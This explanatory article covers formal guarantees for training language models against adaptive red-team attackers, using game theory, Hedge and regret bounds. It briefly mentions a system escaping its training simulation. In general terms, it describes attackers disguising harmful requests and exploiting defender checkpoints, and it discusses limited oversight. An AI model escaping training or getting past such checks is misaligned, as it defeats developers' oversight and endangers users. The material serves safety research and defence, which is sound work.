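# Formal guarantees for training AI models against an adaptive red team

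## Red-teaming during training as a repeated game

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find prompts that draw out harmful answers, and then training it to handle those prompts better. A model that behaves well on ordinary requests may still give dangerous instructions when a request is cleverly worded, and developers want to find such wording before release. An early paper on automated red-teaming, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022), used one language model to write test questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot and a classifier to pick out tens of thousands of offensive replies. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), 324 crowdworkers wrote 38,961 attacks by hand, and the researchers used part of that data to train safer models.

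More recent work attacks the model during training, so the attacks change as the model changes. This kind of training has three roles. The defender is the model that the developer hopes to release, and it should respond safely and usefully. The attacker, which can be a second model, a program or a person, writes prompts meant to make the defender fail. The judge is a classifier or reward model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score.

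Two branches of mathematics deal with situations like this. In online learning, a learner faces a series of problems, possibly chosen by an opponent, and the theory gives upper limits on its total losses. Game theory covers players whose best choices depend on what the others choose.

### One round

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced Self-RedTeam in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In each round, the attacker receives a seed prompt. Some seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files, and others only look similar, such as a request for a program that reads public government files. The attacker rewrites the seed to make a harmful request look innocent or an innocent one look alarming. The defender answers the rewritten prompt without access to the attacker's private reasoning, and the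 judge scores the exchange. Reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, then updates both roles, so the next round starts with slightly different players. In other methods, only one side learns at a time.

The harmless seeds matter because, if every prompt were harmful, the defender could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues therefore penalise the defender for refusing a harmless request as well as for helping with a harmful one.

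Theorems about online learning usually use a loss, a number between 0 and 1 where higher is worse, instead of a score. If the judge's score r runs from −1 to 1, the corresponding loss is (1 − r)/2. If ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the defender's loss in round t, its total loss over T rounds is ℓ<sub>1</sub> + … + ℓ<sub>T</sub>, and its average loss is that sum divided by T.

*Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) describes the standard model, in which a learner chooses among n "experts". Each day the learner picks one, sees the losses of all n, and then updates. For red-teaming, an expert would be one possible version of the defender. The model fits only loosely, because a training run shows the developer how the current defender's responses scored on a prompt, but not how every other version would have scored. Learning theorists call the harder setting, where the learner sees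 only the loss of its choice, bandit feedback.

### Fixed, alternating and joint training

In the simplest schedule, the developer collects a fixed set of attack prompts and trains the defender on them, so the attacks never adapt to what the defender learns. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2026) argues that this leaves the model open to any attack missing from the data.

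In alternating training, the developer trains an attacker against the current defender, trains the defender on the resulting prompts, and repeats both steps until some stopping rule applies. Paulus and colleagues consider the procedure inefficient and possibly unstable, and Liu and colleagues argue that its attackers overfit to exploits that no longer work. Both teams are proposing a replacement, so their criticisms are better read as motivation for their own methods than as findings.

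In joint online training, the attacker and defender keep learning from fresh exchanges with each other. Self-RedTeam does this with one model playing both roles, while Paulus and colleagues' AdvGame uses two separate models. The abstract of *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the two sides as learning simultaneously, but its algorithm freezes the attacker while the defender trains for a set number of steps, then freezes the defender while the attacker trains. A theorem proved for simultaneous updates may not hold for these alternating ones.

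### Oblivious and adaptive attackers

An oblivious attacker commits to its whole sequence of attacks before training starts, though it may choose that sequence at random. An adaptive attacker can base its next attack on everything the defender has done so far. A fixed data set is an oblivious attacker. An attacker model that learns from the defender's answers is adaptive, and so is a person who tries one wording, reads the refusal and tries another.

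An adaptive attacker can choose its whole strategy at the start. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) describes this strategy as a list of functions, one per round, that each take the defender's entire history of actions and return a loss. The attacks therefore depend on what the defender does, even though the functions never change.

The definition in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) also limits what such an attacker knows. The attacker can use the results of the learner's past random choices but not of the current one. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the attacker may have read every earlier response and know exactly how likely each possible reply is without knowing which reply the defender will produce this time.

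Whether an attacker is oblivious or adaptive affects what a developer can learn from a training log. If the attacker is oblivious, the developer can replay the same prompts to see how a stricter defender would have done. An adaptive attacker would have sent the stricter defender different prompts, which the log doesn't contain.

### A game with two defences and two attacks

A strategy is a complete rule for playing. The defender's strategy covers every prompt it might receive, and in practice the model's weights determine it. In a small example with invented numbers, the developer has two versions of the defender. Strict refuses anything that resembles a harmful request, and Lenient accepts any request that comes with an innocent explanation. The attacker can use Disguise, a harmful request inside a harmless story, or Bait, a harmless request in alarming words. Each entry is the defender's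 loss, here the share of attempts on which the defender fails.

| | Disguise | Bait |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Strict** | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Lenient** | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, the game is zero-sum. Each side chooses without seeing the other's current choice, as in the repeated matrix games of *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019).

A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. The attacker's best response to Strict is Bait, and its best response to Lenient is Disguise. Real attackers can find something close to a best response. Perez and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed chatbot, with only a light penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour, and the attacker drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time. It had found one question that worked and kept asking it, and 78% of its questions contained the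 word "invisible".

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. No single cell of the table qualifies: in each one, somebody would rather switch. The players need mixed strategies, which choose among the options at random with set probabilities. Let the defender use Strict with probability p. Its expected loss is then

- against Disguise: 0.1p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.7p
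- against Bait: 0.5p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.3p

The attacker will pick whichever loss is larger, so the defender does best by making the two equal. That gives p = 0.6 and a loss of 0.38 either way. The same calculation for the attacker, who uses Disguise with probability q, sets 0.5 − 0.4q equal to 0.2 + 0.6q, which gives q = 0.3 and again a loss of 0.38.

The agreement follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, which shows that in a finite zero-sum game the lowest loss the defender can guarantee equals the highest loss the attacker can force. This loss is the value of the game. If each player's strategy guarantees that value, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, since each strategy is a best response to the other.

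If the defender deviates slightly from equilibrium, the attacker can gain only a little by responding. Suppose the defender uses Strict with probability 0.65 while the attacker stays at q = 0.3. The attacker could raise the loss from 0.38 to 0.395 by switching entirely to Bait, and the defender could not gain by changing strategy. This pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.015, meaning that neither player can gain more than 0.015 by changing strategy alone.

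An equilibrium can still be unsafe. At this one, the defender fails 38% of the time because the available defences are poor. If we add a third version of the model that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart and loses only 0.05 against each, the defender should always use it. The value then drops to 0.05, and the defender no longer needs to randomise. A language model reads the prompt before it answers, so a defence of this kind is at least possible in principle. Wen and colleagues build that order of play into their game and define the defender's best response separately for every prompt.

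"Mixing" has two other meanings in this subject. Engineers use it for combining data sets. Wen and colleagues train on equal parts harmful and benign prompts, and Liu and colleagues sometimes add ordinary fine-tuning examples to protect the model's conversational quality. In probability theory, a random process mixes if its current state gradually stops depending on its starting state. For example, suppose that each round an attacker keeps its current attack with probability 1/2 and otherwise draws a new one at random from a fixed list. After seven rounds, the chance that it has never drawn again is (1/2)<sup>7</sup>, or less than 1%, so its current attack is almost independent of its first. The number of rounds a process needs to reach this point is its mixing time. Theorems that assume an adaptive attacker mixes use the word in this second sense.

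Few real training set-ups are exactly zero-sum. In a general-sum game, the two payoffs need not cancel, so both players can gain or both can lose from the same change. Paulus and colleagues chose a general-sum game because in a zero-sum one the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. Their attacker instead earns its reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind for the other. However, the minimax theorem no longer applies, and there can be several equilibria with different payoffs.

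### Four kinds of guarantee

If the developer alternates between attack and repair in the original table, with each side switching to its best response in turn, their choices cycle. The developer starts with Lenient, and the attacker uses Disguise, for a loss of 0.8. The developer switches to Strict, which lowers the loss to 0.1. The attacker switches to Bait, which raises it to 0.5, and the developer returns to Lenient, which lowers it to 0.2. The attacker then returns to Disguise, which raises the loss to 0.8 again.

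The average loss around this loop is 0.40, close to the game's value of 0.38. But the developer has to stop training and release a model, and an attacker can inflict a loss of 0.5 on Strict and 0.8 on Lenient. So a good average loss over training doesn't guarantee a good final model. Theorems about this kind of training establish one of four things, which are easy to confuse.

Online learning typically guarantees low average loss over training by bounding regret, the gap between the learner's total loss and that of the best fixed choice on the same attacks. This guarantee covers the run as a whole, so an average loss of 0.01 over 10,000 rounds leaves room for 100 complete failures, which could all come at the end. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, also notes that online training gives only an average-case bound, so single errors can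 still occur.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, and if a plain refusal always counts as safe, then the judge will score the defender's response to any prompt as safe. The result describes the equilibrium and does not specify a training algorithm that reaches it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching an exact equilibrium is hard in practice, and Wen and colleagues say that computing the equilibrium in their own work is generally intractable for large language models.

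**Convergence to the equilibrium.** When two low-regret learners play a zero-sum game against each other, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, a well-established result that *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) relies on. The average strategy is a mixture of the strategies from every step of training. To deploy it, a developer would have to keep every saved version of the defender and draw one at random for each conversation. Developers normally release the last iterate, the model from the final step, which the result doesn't cover. Switching between best responses, as in the loop above, doesn't guarantee even a good average strategy, since an equal mixture of Strict and Lenient still loses 0.45 to Disguise.

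A developer wants a guarantee that the released model will be safe on the next prompt. The weights usually stay fixed for a while after release, and attackers can take their time studying them, so the proof has to cover that particular model and prompts that may never have come up in training.

Each guarantee needs its own proof, but some can be combined. If the final model reaches the equilibrium and the defender is safe at that equilibrium, then the released model is safe, though only against attacks that the game allows and only by the judge's standard. UK AISI notes that safety guarantees based on an equilibrium hold only if training converges sufficiently. An average-case bound can show that a system behaves properly in all but a fraction ε of cases, but keeping the error rate at ε once the system is in use is an open problem, according to UK AISI.

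## Average regret bounds against an adaptive attacker

A defender that fails in 5% of rounds may have done badly against weak attacks or well against strong ones. External regret, the gap from the best fixed choice described earlier, allows for the difference. If the developer uses version i<sub>t</sub> in round t, and ℓ<sub>t</sub>(i) is the loss of version i against that round's attack, the external regret after T rounds is

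R<sub>T</sub> = [ℓ<sub>1</sub>(i<sub>1</sub>) + … + ℓ<sub>T</sub>(i<sub>T</sub>)] − min<sub>i</sub> [ℓ<sub>1</sub>(i) + … + ℓ<sub>T</sub>(i)]

In the Strict and Lenient game, one loop of best responses contains the attacks Disguise, Disguise, Bait and Bait, and the developer loses 1.6 in total. Against those four attacks, Strict would have lost 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.2, and Lenient would have lost 2.0. The regret compared with Strict is therefore 0.4, or 0.1 a round, and it stays at 0.1 a round however long the loop continues. Theorists call a learning algorithm "no-regret" if its average regret tends to zero as T grows, so switching between best responses is not no-regret.

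The comparison keeps the attacks fixed, but an adaptive attacker would have sent Strict different prompts. Policy regret addresses this.

### The Hedge algorithm

Any no-regret algorithm has to randomise. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* points out that an attacker who knows a deterministic rule can work out which version comes next and prepare an attack that defeats only that version. With 1,000 versions and 10,000 rounds, the rule fails in every round. Each attack defeats only one version, so at least one version would have failed no more than 10 times if used throughout.

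Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, is the standard randomised algorithm. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sets it out in a few lines, which for a developer with N candidate versions come to this:

1. Give every version a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw a version at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the attack, find the loss of every version on it, including those that stayed on the shelf.
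4. Multiply each version's weight by e<sup>−ηℓ</sup>, where ℓ is its loss and η is a learning rate, and go back to step 2.

After each attack, Hedge shifts probability towards the option that lost less, but the other always keeps some probability. Suppose η = 0.5 and the first attack is Disguise. Strict loses 0.1 and Lenient 0.8, so their weights fall to 0.951 and 0.670, and the probability of drawing Strict rises from 0.5 to 0.587. If Bait comes next, the weights fall to 0.741 and 0.607, and the probability of drawing Strict drops to 0.550.

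The proof that this works tracks the sum of the weights, W, which starts at N. Let L be Hedge's expected total loss and L* the total loss of the best version.

- The best version finishes with a weight of e<sup>−ηL*</sup>, so W finishes at least that high.
- In each round, W shrinks by a factor equal to the average of e<sup>−ηℓ</sup> over the versions, using Hedge's own probabilities. If m is Hedge's expected loss that round, Hoeffding's lemma (a standard inequality for random quantities with a limited range) shows that this factor is at most e<sup>−ηm + η²/8</sup>. Over T rounds, W therefore finishes no higher than N e<sup>−ηL + η²T/8</sup>.

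Putting the two limits together and taking logarithms gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

Lowering η increases the first term because Hedge learns more slowly, while raising η increases the second because Hedge reacts too strongly to single rounds. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T), as *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) does, makes the two terms equal and gives a regret of at most **√(T ln N / 2)**.

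The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a simpler proof with η = √(2 ln N / T), which yields a bound twice as large, and leaves the sharper bound as an exercise. Better analysis cannot improve the sharper bound, because Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, showed that an opponent can force that much regret on the algorithm. They also proved a lower bound two-thirds as large for a much wider family of algorithms, in which the learning rate can vary over time.

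With N = 1,000 versions and T = 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is √(10,000 × 6.908 / 2), or about 186, which averages 0.019 a round. The bound grows slowly with the number of versions, reaching only 263 for a million. Lowering the average to 0.001 with 1,000 versions would take about 3.5 million rounds. The bound applies only when N is finite, but a neural network's weights can take infinitely many values, so infinite sets of defences need other tools.

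Step 3 takes the most work in practice, because scoring 1,000 versions on 10,000 attacks means generating and judging ten million responses. A developer could instead score the versions on a random sample of rounds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for learners that try to predict a correct action. If an algorithm has regret at most R(k) over k rounds with full feedback, then a variant that gets feedback on about k of the T rounds has regret at most (T/k) × R(k). For Hedge with 1,000 of the 10,000 rounds scored, this bound is 10 × 59, or about 590. The developer has to pick the scored rounds at random, because otherwise the attacker could save its best attacks for the unscored rounds.

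### Why the bound survives an adaptive attacker

The proof above doesn't depend on how the losses are chosen. Its two limits on W hold for any sequence of losses between 0 and 1, so they hold against an adaptive attacker as well as an oblivious one. Even if the attacker computes Hedge's current probabilities exactly and chooses the most damaging attack against them, Hedge's expected loss in that round is still m, the average of the versions' losses weighted by those probabilities.

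This last step fails if the attacker can see which version Hedge has drawn. In the two-by-two game, suppose the defender uses Strict with probability 0.6. An attacker who knows only the probability can inflict a loss of 0.38. An attacker who sees the draw can answer Strict with Bait and Lenient with Disguise, for an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. With many versions the loss gets much larger, because the attacker is again playing against a deterministic rule.

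So the defender needs fresh randomness in every round, and the attacker must commit to its attack before it can observe the result. An appendix to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* uses the same condition to extend a variant of Hedge from oblivious to adaptive attackers. In this variant, the learner sees losses only on randomly chosen rounds. When the attacker writes a single prompt and the defender then answers, training follows the required order. But in a long conversation, if the developer draws a version of the defender at the start and keeps it, the attacker can use the first few messages to work out which version it faces. The theorem can still apply if the whole conversation is treated as one round and an "attack" is a complete plan for what to write after each possible reply.

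### From low regret to equilibrium

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, used an algorithm of this type to give a simple proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem and to solve games approximately.

Let p<sub>t</sub> and q<sub>t</sub> be the defender's and attacker's mixed strategies in round t of a zero-sum game, let M(p, q) be the expected loss when they play p and q, and let V be the average of M(p<sub>t</sub>, q<sub>t</sub>) over the run. Write p̄ and q̄ for the averages of the two players' strategies. If the defender's average regret is ε<sub>D</sub>, no fixed defence would have beaten V by more than ε<sub>D</sub>:

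V ≤ min<sub>p</sub> M(p, q̄) + ε<sub>D</sub>

The attacker wants a high loss, so its average regret ε<sub>A</sub> measures how far it fell short of the best fixed attack:

V ≥ max<sub>q</sub> M(p̄, q) − ε<sub>A</sub>

Together these give

max<sub>q</sub> M(p̄, q) ≤ min<sub>p</sub> M(p, q̄) + ε<sub>D</sub> + ε<sub>A</sub>

The left side is the most an attacker can gain against p̄, and the minimum on the right is the least a defender can lose to q̄. Since M(p̄, q̄) lies between those two numbers, neither player can gain more than ε<sub>D</sub> + ε<sub>A</sub> by switching from its average strategy. This makes p̄ and q̄ an ε-equilibrium with ε = ε<sub>D</sub> + ε<sub>A</sub>, which is how *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) states the theorem. In the Strict and Lenient game, Hedge gives each player a regret of at most 59 over 10,000 rounds, or about 0.006 a round. The defender's average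 strategy therefore loses at most about 0.392 to any attack, compared with the game's value of 0.38.

The bound is tighter if the attacker plays a best response to the defender's current mixture in every round. Then no fixed attack could have done better over the run, so ε<sub>A</sub> drops out and the worst-case loss of p̄ is at most the value plus ε<sub>D</sub>, here 0.386. The lecture notes *Zero-sum Game + Boosting* go through the inequalities. *Subgame Optimal and Prior-Independent Online Algorithms* (2024) describes this as a common technique for games in which one player has finitely many strategies and the other can compute best responses. Only the defender's set of strategies has to be finite, which helps because nobody can list every prompt.

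In the small game, Disguise is the attacker's best response while the defender uses Strict less than 60% of the time, and Bait is the best response above 60%. Hedge starts at 50%, so the attacker uses Disguise, and each use raises the probability of Strict slightly. After about 25 rounds the probability passes 60% and the attacker switches to Bait. From then on, the probability stays within half a percentage point of 60%. Disguise raises it by more than Bait lowers it, in the ratio 7 to 3, so the attacker ends up using Disguise in about 30% of rounds. The players therefore approach the equilibrium strategies, 60% Strict and 30% Disguise, without solving any equations.

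A real attacker will fall short of a best response. If the shortfall averages δ a round, the bound grows by δ. The developer can't measure δ directly without knowing the strongest possible prompt, and I would treat this as the weakest step in applying the theorem to language models.

The guarantee also covers only the mixture p̄, not the final strategy. In the small game the final strategy is also close to equilibrium, but two Hedge players can cycle around the equilibrium without converging. The developer also cannot replace the stored checkpoints with a single network that averages their weights, because a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights.

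The mixture can also contain a very bad checkpoint. Suppose the developer saves 1,000 checkpoints and one of them fails on every harmful request. That checkpoint adds only 0.001 to the average loss, but an attacker who opens 1,000 conversations, each with a freshly drawn checkpoint, has a 63% chance of getting it at least once.

### Rare disasters

Some failures are so serious that a low average rate is not good enough. Even if one of the 1,000 versions never fails, the bound permits Hedge about 186 complete failures in 10,000 rounds. Over a longer run, the permitted rate falls but the permitted number of failures rises, reaching about 1,858 in a million rounds.

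If the developer knows that a perfect version exists, a better method is for the defender to choose only between complying and refusing, following the majority of the versions that have made no mistakes so far. Each mistake the defender makes eliminates at least half of the remaining versions. Starting with 1,000 versions, it therefore makes at most nine mistakes, however long the run, though that is still far too many for some kinds of harm.

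In *Handling adversarial errors*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he thinks learning theory can often bound the number of mistakes but can guarantee little about when they happen, so a safe design should survive a few mistakes at the worst possible moments. He also considers giving up supervised learning or understanding it far more deeply, but finds both alternatives unpromising.

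Christiano also warns that one "mistake" in the theory can correspond to many bad decisions in practice. If an overseer checks 1% of decisions at random, the learner makes about 100 bad decisions for each one the overseer corrects. His main example is a system that must tell whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is odd or even. The overseer splits the range in half, checks that the answers for the halves are consistent with the original answer, picks one half at random and repeats, down to a single number. If the system wrongly classifies 1 as prime, its overall answer is wrong, but each run of checks has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching the number 1. He concludes that something has to direct the learner's attention to the cases most likely to surprise it, which is what the attacker does in red-teaming.

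His *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) proposes a way to do it. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once. He assumes that the developer has an oracle, such as a human reviewer, that can recognise catastrophes in both real and invented transcripts. Before each real episode, the developer searches all possible situations for one in which the system would act catastrophically, trains on it with a reward of −1, and searches again. The number of catastrophes found this way, all of them in invented transcripts, is at most the time needed to learn a catastrophe-free policy plus the number of episodes.

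The search is exponentially large, so Christiano suggests replacing it with an attacker that earns a reward for producing catastrophic transcripts. The real episode goes ahead only after the attacker has lost a set number of games in a row. This test is much weaker than the search, because a defender that fails in 0.1% of the attacker's games still has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 in a row, and a stronger attacker might beat it far more often. Christiano doubts that the approach can work alone. It also requires a judge more competent than the system in training, and the existence of a policy that avoids catastrophe whatever happens. A commenter on the post objected that no such policy exists if the environment can do anything and the oracle looks only at outcomes, because some environments produce a disaster regardless of what the system does.

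### Using up mistakes in training

Christiano's proposal relies on the fact that some errors are acceptable in training but not in deployment. For example, if the defender writes dangerous instructions in a closed training run, the developer can delete them. *Online Learning 2*, a post describing an idea of Jessica Taylor's, formalizes this with an exploration phase, in which catastrophic choices are allowed, and a deployment phase, in which the learner must almost always avoid them.

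Exploration on ordinary inputs would take too long. If one request in a million triggers a disaster, the learner has to see about a million requests to find one. In the post, the learner therefore samples from a guess about where the disasters are. If one input in a hundred under that guess triggers a disaster, a hundred samples will usually include one. The proof requires the guess to give every dangerous input at least a fixed fraction of its proper weight, for every candidate policy, and the post concedes that such a guess may be very hard to find. The post also notes that the separation between phases fails if the system can escape its training simulation.

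If the regret bound is 186 and the defender's regret has already reached 186 in training, there would be almost no room for later failures. To rely on this, the developer would need to know the exact bound and have an attacker able to find every mistake the defender could make. Without such an attacker, regret in training stays below the bound, which leaves room for failures later. If the defender has regret of 50 after 9,000 rounds, measured against a version that never fails, it can fail 136 times in the last 1,000 rounds and still satisfy the bound.

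A more basic difficulty is that regret bounds apply only to a learner that keeps receiving feedback and updating. Once the developer freezes the weights, the defender can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Christiano points out that if a system is trained for a month and then released in a static form, there is no guarantee about its behaviour without strong assumptions about the training data.

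### Asking for help

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell change the objective. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Repeated small risks lower the product much more than the average. A learner with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe in each round has an average payoff of 0.999, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000.

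The learner can ask a mentor what to do, and otherwise receives no feedback. Its regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The goal is for both total regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

Their first theorem shows that, in general, a learner that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds has worst-case regret approaching 1, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Asking about one section tells the learner nothing about the others, so it has to guess in every section it hasn't asked about. As a rough example, with 10,000 rounds, 100 questions and 1,000 sections, the learner guesses wrongly in about 4,500 rounds. If each wrong guess carries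 an average 1 in 4,000 risk of catastrophe, the learner has about a 32% chance of avoiding one. With a million rounds and 1,000 questions, the same construction lowers that chance to about 2%.

The positive theorem needs three further conditions:

- **Local generalisation.** If the mentor's action is safe for one input, it is nearly as safe for a similar input. Formally, using the mentor's action for input x′ on input x changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′.
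- **A learnable mentor.** The mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the learner knows, and the class is simple enough for ordinary online learning. For some classes, this also requires the attacker to be smooth.
- **A way to measure unfamiliarity.** The learner can compute the distance from the current input to the nearest relevant one it has asked about.

The algorithm runs a version of Hedge over the possible mentor policies and queries the mentor in some randomly chosen rounds. It also queries the mentor whenever the current input is too far from every earlier query that the mentor answered with the action Hedge has just selected. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the loss from each one. With two possible actions and inputs described by n numbers, total regret shrinks in proportion to T<sup>−1/(2n+1)</sup>, apart from constants and a logarithmic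 factor, while the number of queries grows roughly as T<sup>(4n+1)/(4n+2)</sup>.

These rates are reasonable only when n is small. Halving the main term of the regret bound takes 8 times as many rounds for n = 1 and about two million times as many for n = 10. The theorem shows that safe learning with a mentor is possible in principle, but language models usually represent text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so it gives no usable bound for a chatbot.

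Local generalisation is also a demanding assumption in red-teaming. An attacker looks for a harmful request that resembles a harmless one, as Self-RedTeam's attacker does when it rewrites its seeds. The assumption can hold if the measure of distance separates the two, but a defender with a measure that reliably does this would already have solved much of its problem. The attacker can also send strange prompts to use up the mentor's time, since the limit on questions grows with the spread of the inputs. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so a defender that learns from a careless mentor may be just as careless.

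The later paper by Plaut and colleagues shows that other learning algorithms can replace Hedge, and extends the result to environments where actions have lasting effects. In those environments, the learner's average regret and its rate of asking for help both approach zero. Regret here compares the learner with a mentor who starts in the same situation and then faces the situations that its own actions lead to, whereas external regret would judge both on the situations the learner reached.

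## Policy regret and attackers that respond to the defence

When an attacker reacts to the defence, external regret compares the developer's losses with those from an impossible run, in which the attacker responds to one version while the developer uses another. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) made this objection in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* and proposed measuring policy regret instead.

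Suppose that, in the Strict and Lenient game, the attacker always plays the best response to the version the developer used in the previous round. A developer who always uses Strict then meets Bait and loses 0.5 a round. Changing to Lenient would be worse, because the developer would lose 0.2 once and then 0.8 in every later round, after the attacker changed to Disguise. External regret makes Lenient look like the better choice because it compares the two versions on the same Bait attacks. Lenient would have lost only 0.2 a round on those, so the external regret of always using Strict grows by 0.3 a round.

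To define policy regret, let f<sub>t</sub>(i<sub>1</sub>, …, i<sub>t</sub>) be the loss in round t if the developer has used versions i<sub>1</sub> to i<sub>t</sub> so far. The policy regret after T rounds is

P<sub>T</sub> = E[f<sub>1</sub>(i<sub>1</sub>) + … + f<sub>T</sub>(i<sub>1</sub>, …, i<sub>T</sub>)] − min<sub>i</sub> [f<sub>1</sub>(i) + … + f<sub>T</sub>(i, …, i)]

where E averages over the developer's random draws. The last bracket is the total loss of version i on the attacks that i itself would have provoked. Against an oblivious attacker, policy regret and external regret are the same. In the example, the developer who always uses Strict has a policy regret of zero, since the only alternative is to lose 0.8 a round with Lenient. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) asks whether low policy regret implies low external regret, and here it clearly doesn't.

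Low external regret can also be a bad sign because, as Arora and colleagues point out, a learner can keep it low by making the alternatives look worse. Suppose one version of the defender reveals hints that help the attacker write prompts no version can handle. If the developer keeps using that version, all the versions fail equally on the resulting attacks, and external regret stops growing.

Policy regret also has limits. It compares the developer with a single fixed version, which may be a poor benchmark. Against the attacker above, a developer who alternates between Strict and Lenient loses only 0.15 a round, because each attack arrives one round too late. Policy regret also adds up losses from rounds already played. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, note that a player with only one strategy always has zero regret but still has to decide whether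 that strategy will work in the next game.

### An attacker that never forgets

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive attacker. Arora and colleagues prove this with an attacker that sees the developer's first choice and then never changes its behaviour. Suppose the attacker responds to a first choice of Lenient by using a prompt that defeats both versions in every later round, for a loss of 1 each round, and responds to a first choice of Strict by sending prompts that both versions handle perfectly.

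A developer who chooses the first version by tossing a fair coin has an expected loss of about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Always using Strict would have had zero loss, so policy regret is also about 5,000, and it grows in proportion to T. External regret is zero because both versions have the same loss in each round. The developer sees feedback only after making the first choice, which is the only one that affects the loss.

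The developer is more likely to fall into the trap when there are more versions to choose from, because the attacker can spare only the version that the developer's algorithm is least likely to pick first. With 1,000 versions, the developer falls into the trap at least 99.9% of the time.

Some attackers can do similar damage without an irreversible first step. Arora and colleagues describe one that defeats EXP3, a relative of Hedge for learners that see only the loss of the version they used. The attacker copies EXP3's calculations and sets each version's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 currently gives it. EXP3 therefore drifts towards using all versions equally, and with two versions it loses 0.5 a round. If a developer stuck to one version instead, the losses would fade, because the attacker's copy of EXP3 would give that version less and less probability.

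An attacker trained by reinforcement learning has unlimited memory in the theorem's sense, because its weights reflect every update since the start of training, though it is unlikely to decide everything on one observation. If a trick earns reward against an early checkpoint of the defender, the attacker may keep using it long after that checkpoint has been replaced. A useful bound needs an assumption that limits how much the defender's early checkpoints can affect later attacks.

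### Holding each version for a block of rounds

The simplest assumption is that the attacker is memory-bounded, so that its next attack depends only on the developer's last m choices. The attacker in the first example has m = 1. Arora and colleagues show how to turn an ordinary no-regret algorithm into one with low policy regret against such attackers:

1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
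2. At the start of each block, let the algorithm choose a version, and use that version for the whole block.
3. At the end of the block, give the algorithm the average loss, as if the block had been a single round.

For the proof, suppose the algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), even against an adaptive attacker. It makes T/τ choices, each lasting τ rounds, so its external regret over the blocks is at most τR(T/τ). This regret compares the developer with some version i that takes over at the start of a block, while the attacker still remembers the previous version.

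After m rounds of i, the attacker remembers nothing else. Its attacks are then exactly those it would have sent if the developer had used i from the beginning. The two comparisons can therefore differ only in the first m rounds of each block, by at most 1 a round, which comes to mT/τ over the run. An incomplete block at the end adds at most τ, so

policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

If R(J) = C√J, the first term is C√(τT). Longer blocks increase this term because the algorithm makes fewer choices, and they reduce the second term because the attacker has to adjust less often. The two terms balance when τ is proportional to T<sup>1/3</sup>, and both then grow as T<sup>2/3</sup>.

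For EXP3 with two versions, C is about 3.1. With m = 1 and a million rounds, the bound on policy regret is lowest with blocks of about 74 rounds, at about 40,400, or 0.04 per round. EXP3's bound on external regret over the same number of rounds is about 3,100. To bring average policy regret down to 0.1, a developer needs about 66,000 rounds with two versions and about 330 million with 1,000.

Hedge has a much better bound for large collections, but it needs the loss of every version. Calculating those losses here would require knowing how the attacker would have responded if each of the other versions had been in use for the whole block, which the logged prompts don't show.

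The developer doesn't need to know m, as long as the blocks are longer than m. A developer who does know it can ignore the first m losses in each block. The attacker's memory of earlier blocks then doesn't affect the losses the algorithm uses, so an algorithm with a guarantee against oblivious attackers is enough.

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning would meet the assumption if the developer retrained it from the same starting weights each time, against only the last m versions of the defender. The developer would also have to clear the optimiser's state and any stored successful prompts. The alternating schedule of Wen and colleagues holds the defender fixed while the attacker trains, which resembles a block, but the behaviour of an attacker that keeps its weights between phases still depends on the earlier phases.

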